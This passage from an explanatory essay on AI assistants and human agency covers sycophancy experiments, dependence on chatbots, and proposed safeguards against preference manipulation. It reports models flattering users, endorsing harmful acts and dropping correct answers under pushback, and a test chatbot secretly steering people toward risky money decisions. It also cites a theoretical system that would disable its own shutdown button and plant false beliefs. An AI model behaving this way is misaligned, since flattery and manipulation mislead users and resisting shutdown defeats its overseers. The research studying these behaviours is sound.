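Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer. To test whether such a model favors disempowering replies, the researchers used 360 artificial conversations that invited one. They generated 32 replies to each and had the preference model pick the best from samples of increasing size. If half of all replies were disempowering, a model that always avoided them would pick one only when the sample contained nothing else. That would happen 6% of the time with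 four replies and 0.4% with eight. With Anthropic's standard preference model, the rate of disempowering replies hardly changed as the samples grew, so the model neither strongly encouraged such replies nor discouraged them.

Some of those replies may have done no harm. In one conversation, a user with a report due at five hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon and asks Claude to "just decide for me". One reply tells them to stop and eat. The other also suggests eating, but says the user knows their own situation best and asks which option sounds more doable. The researchers' grading system counted only the first reply as disempowering, and the preference model scored that reply much higher, at 0.84 compared with −0.14. Most people in the user's position would probably prefer it too.

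### A rise without a known cause

Among the conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, particularly after May 2025. Personal topics became more common, but the share also rose within those topics. New versions of Claude came out at about the same time, although the rise was spread over several months. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. Or, as Claude got better at programming, fewer people may have complained about faulty code, which would leave personal conversations as a larger part of the sample.

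Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, so more flattery is not an obvious explanation. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy further is necessary but won't be enough, because users also actively hand over their judgement. These findings concern one company's users, and other assistants reply differently and attract different people.

### Experiments with flattering advice

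Experiments can show what effect an assistant's replies have, which observing conversations can't. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, reports three experiments with 2,405 people and tests of 11 language models on requests for advice. The models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than human advisers did. Some of the requests came from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers used 2,000 posts in which other readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong (Stanford, 2026). When users described harmful acts, including deceitful and illegal ones, the models endorsed them 47% of the time.

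In the first two experiments, participants read about a dispute and then a reply that either flattered or challenged the person at fault. In the third, according to PsyPost, participants exchanged eight rounds of messages with a chatbot about a real dispute from their past. Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026) reports that people who received flattery became 25% more convinced that they were right than people who didn't, and 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They also trusted the flattering system more and were more willing to use it again. According to The Decoder, neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI system weakened the effect on their judgement of the dispute.

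The other system pushed back, so some of the difference may be due to criticism making people doubt themselves. The researchers also could not know who was at fault in the participants' own disputes, so some people may have been right to stay convinced. And they measured what people said they would do, not whether anyone apologised.

In an experiment by Hall and Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that challenged them, or an ordinary one included for comparison (described in Lee, 2026, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*). People liked the affirming chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed replies.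 The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the affirming one, which suggests that people can have a flattering conversation with a chatbot that wasn't specially designed to flatter them.

Hall and Hart did not test whether anyone made a better decision. A chatbot that contradicts someone on a bad day might make them think harder without helping them. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Sinan Aral's research group there doubts that the case against sycophancy is complete. The group is running an experiment on how people respond to different amounts of it.

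Models still abandon correct answers when users object. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London, in which researchers disputed 15 models' correct answers about the climate. All 15 abandoned a significant share of their answers, mostly at the first objection. In Illingworth's own smaller test, only one of three popular assistants gave in. If an assistant can drop a correct answer about the climate because a user objects, its agreement about the user's sister or job is weak evidence that the user is right.

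### Following advice and depending on it

Many people act on what assistants tell them. Lee reports a South Korean government survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the past month. Of these, 449 had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8% of that group said they had made a major decision, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, on its advice. That is about 80 people, or 8% of those surveyed. Some may have been close to deciding anyway, and some of the decisions may have been good.

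Some users go beyond following advice and come to depend on the assistant. Sharma and colleagues rate dependence as severe when a user cannot get through the day without the assistant, which they found in about 1 in 2,500 conversations with Claude. Some of these users asked whether to shower or eat first and worried about running out of messages. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user could not rely on other people for support. A single transcript can't show whether isolation led these users to Claude or relying on Claude left them more isolated.

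PsyPost describes interviews in which one ChatGPT user felt "completely paralyzed" when the service went down during a work project. Many office workers would say the same about losing their internet connection, so this reaction is less alarming than it sounds. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) covers a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that these bonds can be meaningful, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

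Jason Phang and others at OpenAI and MIT ran a randomised trial in 2025 in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. Those who used it most also reported more dependence on it. But the researchers randomly assigned the version of the chatbot and the kind of conversation, not the amount of use, so people who were already prone to depend on it may have used it more.

Sharma and colleagues cite two other randomised trials of sustained use, by Hannah Kirk and others and by Lennart Luettgau and others. Neither found a clear long-term benefit to well-being, although Luettgau's participants readily followed the personal advice they received. Together with the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, these trials make it plausible that people come to rely on assistants without gaining much, but they don't show how often people become unable to manage without them.

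### When is it reasonable to defer?

A patient who takes the pills her doctor prescribes has not lost agency in any worrying sense, because she wants to get well and the doctor knows more about how to do it. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference is not disempowering in itself. They say the same about losing a skill, unless people need it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on that judgement. A sailor with GPS can safely forget how to navigate by the stars. Sharma and colleagues also accept that users may approve of directive replies because people have a robust desire to defer. They think safety should come before encouraging independent choice when someone is in an acute crisis.

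One could go further and argue that people often exchange control for safety. Airline passengers, for example, leave the landing to the pilot. In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people would reasonably give up most of their natural liberty to a ruler who could protect them from one another. By the same reasoning, it might be sensible for Ruth to let an assistant choose her jobs and flats if it made fewer disastrous choices than she does.

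The comparison with a doctor is weaker when the question is what to aim for. Doctors learn which drugs are likely to work, but no training teaches anyone how much Ruth should care about living near her sister. Patients also have protections that Ruth lacks. Sharma and colleagues point out that doctors' control over treatment can also disempower patients. Doctors therefore receive ethical training and have a duty to respect patients' autonomy and act in their interests.

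They see deference as more dangerous when people have not given informed consent or lack adequate safeguards. This suggests a reply to the argument from safety, which is that deference should be informed and reversible. To be informed, Ruth would need to know how her assistant tends to weigh career against family, and that it is more likely than a human adviser to tell her she is right. At present she would struggle to find out how it weighs career against family, because researchers are still working out which values different models express and how consistently.

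People sometimes misjudge a bargain, so it matters whether they can reverse it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person should not be free to sell himself into slavery, because that one act would give up all his later freedom. Asking an assistant for advice is very different, because Ruth can close the app whenever she likes.

Neither condition can be absolute. Patients agree to irreversible operations they only partly understand, and we don't usually say they have given up their agency. A more reasonable rule is that the harder a decision is to undo, the more people should know beforehand. Someone who lets Claude decide when to have lunch hardly needs to know anything first. Ruth needs to know more before letting Claude decide whether she moves, and a society would need to know far more before giving AI systems control it could not take back.

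But being able to leave protects Ruth only if she might someday want to. The Claude users who adopted false beliefs could have stopped at any time, but they rated their conversations more favourably than the average user did.

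## What could protect people's ability to form their own goals?

Ruth's freedom to close the app may come too late to protect her, so other protections would have to work while her goals are still forming. Developers could change how they train AI systems, designers could change what people see during a conversation, and governments could ban some kinds of influence. Researchers have tested few of these measures outside simulations or single sessions.

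### Penalising changes in what people want

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies predict how a recommender system will change its users before they release it. The company first trains a model to estimate people's preferences and how these develop, using records of what earlier systems showed people and what those people chose. It can then run a new system on simulated users and see how their preferences change.

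The same model can supply a penalty during training. The system's score becomes:

score = V(now) + V(start) + V(natural)

V(now) is the value of the recommendations judged by users' tastes at the time, and it is the only thing an ordinary system tries to increase. V(start) is the value of the same recommendations judged by the tastes users began with. V(natural) is their value judged by the tastes users would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

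Suppose a system could change the reader from preferring essays to preferring clips, while random recommendations would have left her taste unchanged. A day of essays scores 6 by each of the three standards, or 18 in total. After the change, a day of clips scores 9 by her new taste but only 3 by each of the other two standards, or 15 in total. A system trained on this score would therefore keep recommending essays. But if a day of clips scored more than 12 by her new taste, the system would again gain by changing her, given enough time.

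In the simulation, three of the systems scored as follows:

| System | V(now) | V(start) | V(natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Considers only the next step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty worked, but it reduced engagement by about 30% compared with the unpenalised system that planned ahead. The paper describes this reduction as slight, though a company that depends on engagement might consider it significant.

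These figures come from a test in which the researchers knew exactly how their simulated users' tastes changed. A company would have to rely on the learned model, which made the unpenalised system look safer than it was. The model estimated that system's V(natural) at 2.05 when the true value was −1.09, though it still ranked the penalised system higher. The researchers also chose a setting that rewards manipulation, and acknowledge that real preferences depend on many beliefs their simulation leaves out.

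### Removing the motive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, tried to remove a system's incentive to influence people, rather than penalize the influence. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate interference can easily do harm, as with people's preferences. They train the system to ignore any reward it could gain by changing the delicate part.

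They illustrate this with a system that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. A shorter path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and an ordinary system learns to push the person into the river. Under the new objective, the system scores each plan as though the person stayed on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the system takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, it will use the short one.

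A recommender system trained like this would value each recommendation as though the user's tastes developed in some default way. If the default were the essay reader's original taste, a day of clips would always count as 3 units, however much she came to like them. The system would therefore never gain by changing her taste, whereas in the other method a large enough reward could outweigh the penalty.

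Developers can set the default by simulating how tastes would develop under a system they trust, assuming a simple rule for how tastes drift, or holding tastes fixed. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. Users' tastes drifted more slowly, predictions stayed about as accurate, and training time rose by less than 15%.

But the simulated users' interests still drifted. They became more interested in whatever they saw, so even a system that chose articles at random changed them. An accurate system changed them faster because it showed them the same topics more often. The method protects people only if influence that the system has no incentive to exert is mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that this may be true of political views, since people already face pressure from many directions, but they admit it is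 hard to prove. The experiments on choice blindness and writing suggestions give some reason to doubt it, at least for opinions that people hold loosely.

### Capping the total

A cap on influence would cover accidental effects as well as motivated ones. *Constructive Alignment*, a 2026 paper by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, proposes two limits. Both use the distance between a person's preferences with the system and her preferences under some baseline, such as minimal intervention:

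Δ(t) = d(average preferences at time t with the system, average preferences at time t under the baseline)

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every time t

Here d measures distance and T is the end of the period. B limits the total influence over the period, and δ_max is meant to limit how fast preferences change.

Suppose that Ruth, without the assistant, would rate her interest in ambitious jobs at 50 out of 100 every month. If the assistant raises her rating by 5 points in the first month and keeps it there, the monthly distances from this baseline add up to 60 over a year. If it adds 1 point a month instead, the distances run from 1 to 12 and add up to 78. With B at 60 and δ_max at 5, the rules permit the sudden change and forbid the gradual one. As written, the second limit restricts how far Ruth's preferences may be from the baseline. To restrict how fast they move, it would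 have to apply to the change from one month to the next.

The formula also compares averages. Suppose the assistant would make Ruth much more ambitious if their conversations went one way and much less ambitious if they went another. If the two changes were equally large and equally likely, her average preference would stay the same, and the formula would give an influence of zero.

Developers could fix both problems. Choosing B and measuring preferences well enough to apply it would be harder, and *Constructive Alignment* leaves these questions open and reports no experiments. It sensibly suggests stricter requirements for systems that are persistent, personalised or very influential, and Ruth's assistant is all three.

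### Influence compared with what?

Each of these methods needs an estimate of what a person would have wanted without the system's influence, which nobody can observe. In the 2022 study, Carroll and colleagues say that the ideal comparison would be a person who could take in everything available and fully control how her tastes developed. Because no such person exists, they used random recommendations instead.

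Random recommendations also influence people. In one simulation, they moved users' tastes in the opposite direction from ordinary recommendation systems. The effect in real life would depend on the catalogue. If most of the available videos provoke outrage, most of a random selection will too, and users' "natural" tastes will partly reflect what video makers chose to produce.

Comparing Ruth with a version of herself who didn't have this assistant is not much easier. Without it, she would have talked to her sister, read a careers website or used a rival assistant, and each might have led her to a different goal.

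Even if we knew what people would have wanted without an AI system's influence, those wants might not be worth protecting. *Constructive Alignment* concedes that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing path involves addiction or violence. For teaching, it suggests comparing the system with a human tutor, but someone then has to decide how much a good tutor should change what a pupil wants. Carroll and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that beneficial influence may be the main reason to use a therapy chatbot or an educational assistant.

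It therefore seems better to use baselines as warnings than as targets. The 2022 study similarly proposes that companies investigate a system if the changes it causes differ greatly from changes they have reason to trust. The company behind Ruth's assistant could compare its users with people who use no assistant, a rival assistant or a human careers adviser. If its users became more ambitious than all the other groups, the company should find out why, even if nobody could say which comparison was the right one.

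### Keeping options open

Empowerment avoids some of this difficulty because a system can be built to increase what people are able to do without information about what they want. Empowerment is usually measured by how strongly a person's actions affect what happens next.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to programming assistants, which often write a large block of code based on a wrong guess about what the programmer intends. They trained an assistant to write only the predictable part and then stop, leaving the next real decision to the programmer. During training, a language model estimated how likely each continuation was, and the assistant learned to produce the longest one that satisfied:

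probability of the whole continuation > 2^(−η)

A larger η lets the assistant write more before stopping. If each word or symbol were 90% likely, the assistant could write two with an η of 0.32 and 26 with an η of 4.

Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one with a cap on suggestion length, and 78% said they would enjoy using the empowering assistant more. It made about 208 suggestions per person, of which people accepted 8.1%, while the ordinary assistant made about 333, of which they accepted 6.2%. People also deleted less of the code they had accepted from the empowering assistant. The study was small and limited to competitive programming problems, and people may have preferred the empowering assistant just because its suggestions were fewer and shorter.

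The method has a more basic problem for personal decisions, because it treats a predictable step as one that a person doesn't need to take herself. That is reasonable for routine code, but Ruth may be most predictable where she is acting out of habit, and those may be the choices she most needs to reconsider. For example, if she has talked only about her career for two years, "I'll take the job" is a very likely way to finish her sentence.

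Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure empowerment by the goals a person could reach. With their preferred setting, the formula is:

power = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₖ²)

Each C is the chance that the person would reach one possible goal if she pursued it, reduced for delay. Squaring the chances favours reliable options. If Ruth could be sure of reaching either of two goals, her power would be log₂(2) = 1 bit. If she had a 50% chance of reaching each of four goals, it would be log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

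Mitelut and colleagues' agency penalty has a similar aim, but this formula counts every goal Ruth might ever have, not only her current ones. A system that maximised it would gain nothing by making her want only what is easy to provide, which is an advantage over training on satisfaction. However, a system could keep all of Ruth's options open and still push her toward one of them, and the push would not change the formula's value unless it affected what she could do later.

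Heitzig and Potham work out how such a system would probably behave. It would offer people many options, but not so many that they were overwhelmed. It would sometimes ask for confirmation before doing something final. In one example, it asks once if people give the wrong order 10% of the time. Some predictions are less welcome. In most versions of one example, the system lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently end its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach their goals. And because the formula counts what Ruth can do with the system's help, becoming dependent on it would not lower her score. Heitzig and Potham suggest countering this by making the system plan as though it might one day fail.

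All of this is theory, and the paper calls for independent attempts to find faults in it. The paper addresses conflicts between people by giving extra weight to those with the least power. With one setting, no benefit to three other people could justify reducing a person's options from two to one.

Simulations suggest that such conflicts would be common. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) placed an assistant, its user and a bystander in 110 small virtual worlds. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's. When the assistant instead maximised the sum of both, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those worlds, but the user earned less reward overall. If Ruth's assistant protected her sister's options too, it might sometimes help Ruth less.

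### Exposing manipulation as it happens

Designers can also protect people without changing the AI system itself. Smith, Eslami and colleagues tested a chat window that points out manipulation during a conversation in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (October 2026). They recruited 500 people in the United States to choose a topic and ask a chatbot for advice, and analysed the responses of 488 of them. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing people who asked about managing money toward risky decisions.

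About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a label under each manipulative reply identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could open the reply to see the relevant phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. People with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's position, and people with the warnings moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. These warnings helped much more than those in the experiments with writing assistants and sponsored books. One plausible reason is that they pointed to particular phrases while people were reading those phrases. But the notice also told people that the chatbot might be manipulating them, and the experiment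 can't separate its effect from that of the labels.

People could benefit from the warnings without arguing with the chatbot. In about 40% of their messages, those who saw the warnings simply continued the conversation. When they objected, they usually disputed the advice and rarely confronted the chatbot about its motives. Those who more often went along with the chatbot tended to move further toward its position.

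The warnings also lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's honesty, ethics and competence, which was mostly appropriate because it was trying to mislead them. But the experiment included no honest chatbot, so we don't know how much good advice people would reject if the labels were sometimes wrong, or whether some people were only resisting pressure. After the researchers revealed the deception, trust in AI assistants in general had fallen in both groups, and the belief that assistants have their users' interests at heart had fallen further among people who had seen the warnings.

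The labels were accurate because the chatbot wrote down its tactic before each reply and passed this plan to the interface. A real manipulator is unlikely to disclose its tactics. Smith and colleagues also tried to detect tactics from the text alone. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two human judges agreed with each other at only 0.35 to 0.49, and a language model agreed with them at 0.01 to 0.11. Without a much better detector, the experiment mainly shows what accurate warnings could do. It also measured beliefs in a single session, so it provides no direct evidence about goals or about what happens as people get used to the labels.

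### Thinking before asking

A simpler measure is to make people decide before they see the AI system's answer. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 199 people chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier, with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own choice first, while others had to wait for the advice or request it. These groups followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately saw the advice and an explanation, though they still followed it too often. People disliked the designs that helped them most, and those who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others.

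Questions can help too. In 2023, Valdemar Danry and colleagues asked 204 people to judge whether statements were logically sound. They did better when an AI system asked a question that drew attention to the reasoning than when it explained what was wrong.

Deciding first does not prevent slower influence, though. Glickman and Sharot's participants answered first every time, but their answers still moved toward the AI system's bias. These tasks also had right answers, unlike Ruth's choice. For her, a first answer may be most useful as a written record of what mattered to her before she mentioned the job offer.

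### Inoculation

Inoculation teaches people to recognise a manipulative technique before they encounter it. A teacher, video or game warns them about the technique, shows them a weak example and explains what is wrong with it. According to Smith and colleagues, John Banas and Stephen Rains estimated in a 2010 meta-analysis that inoculation and forewarning had an effect of about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations, which is fairly large for such a brief treatment.

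The effect of inoculation against misinformation fades. In 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported five experiments with 11,759 people. Inoculation by text or video could still work after a month, while the effect of games wore off sooner. Reminders helped people remember what they had learned and prolonged the protection.

Whether inoculation works against AI is less clear. Warning people beforehand about a biased writing assistant did not reduce its effect on their opinions. Live warnings did help in the 2026 experiment, but they appeared during the conversation, so people did not have to recognise anything unaided. Inoculation also teaches people to recognise particular tactics, but the most persuasive AI systems rely mainly on making many factual claims. If Ruth learned to spot flattery and false urgency, she would still have trouble resisting an assistant that calmly gave her 37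 reasons to move.

### The European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It covers them only if the techniques noticeably weaken people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm to somebody or are reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

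The ban covers systems designed to distort behaviour and those that have that effect without being designed to. It could therefore apply to systems that learn to manipulate people by trial and error, although the word "purposefully" leaves this open to dispute.

The harm threshold excludes much of what could happen to Ruth. A chatbot that tricked her out of her savings would probably meet it. A court would find it much harder to say that she suffered significant harm by taking a better-paid job and gradually caring less about her family. She would also have to show that she would otherwise have decided differently, so the law has the same missing-baseline problem as the training methods. Without a threshold, however, the ban might cover a lot of ordinary advertising.

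### What developers promise

Developers have made broader commitments than the law requires. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values, including human agency. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which means that, within OpenAI's limits, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of it. Relying on instructions in this way is reasonable for most requests, but Mitelut and colleagues' objection still applies if the model has helped to shape those instructions.

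Under Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why, Claude should influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take this as a sign that something has gone wrong. The constitution accepts people relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. This standard is close to Frankfurt's test and has the same weakness.

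Written commitments matter only if training makes models follow them. In the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, Anthropic's standard preference model neither strongly encouraged disempowering replies nor discouraged them. This suggests that at least this part of the training did not enforce the commitment.

Outsiders can test models as well. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) uses simulated users to measure how well assistants support human agency. In its learning test, a user, typically a student, asks for guidance on a question without being told the answer. The assistant scores well if it gives background and real help but leaves the last step to the student. Across the whole benchmark, the assistants of 2025 gave low to moderate support. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulating users' values. Newer models may behave differently. The learning test is also fairly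 easy in one respect, because the user explicitly asks not to hear the answer. Testing what an assistant does when a student just wants the homework finished would reveal more.

### Help with people's own goals

AI systems can also strengthen agency. Nicky Terblanche and colleagues (2022) compared two ten-month randomised trials of coaching. In one, people worked toward their goals with human coaches, and in the other with a fairly simple chatbot. Both groups made more progress than people without a coach, and by the end the chatbot was as effective as the human coaches. The trials measured whether people achieved goals they had set, not whether they had chosen those goals well.

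There is also evidence that structured help can clarify what people value, though most of it isn't about AI. Patient decision aids, such as leaflets and websites, explain treatment options and often ask patients what matters most to them. A 2024 Cochrane review of more than 200 studies found that people who used these aids were more likely to make informed choices that matched their values. Before discussing salaries, an assistant could similarly ask Ruth how often she wants to see her sister, though the order of its questions would also influence her.

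Helping someone act on her values gets harder when she changes her mind. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order her a burger. Refusing would protect a goal that Alice set for herself but override what she wants now, while obeying would make the assistant useless as a defence against temptation.

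Alice could settle part of this in advance by choosing how firmly the assistant should hold her to the plan. She might want it to remind her once, wait ten minutes and then order whatever she asks for. That would give her earlier goal some weight without giving the assistant the final decision. Ruth would find such a rule harder to write, because she would have to anticipate a change in what she cares about, while Alice already knows which temptation to expect.
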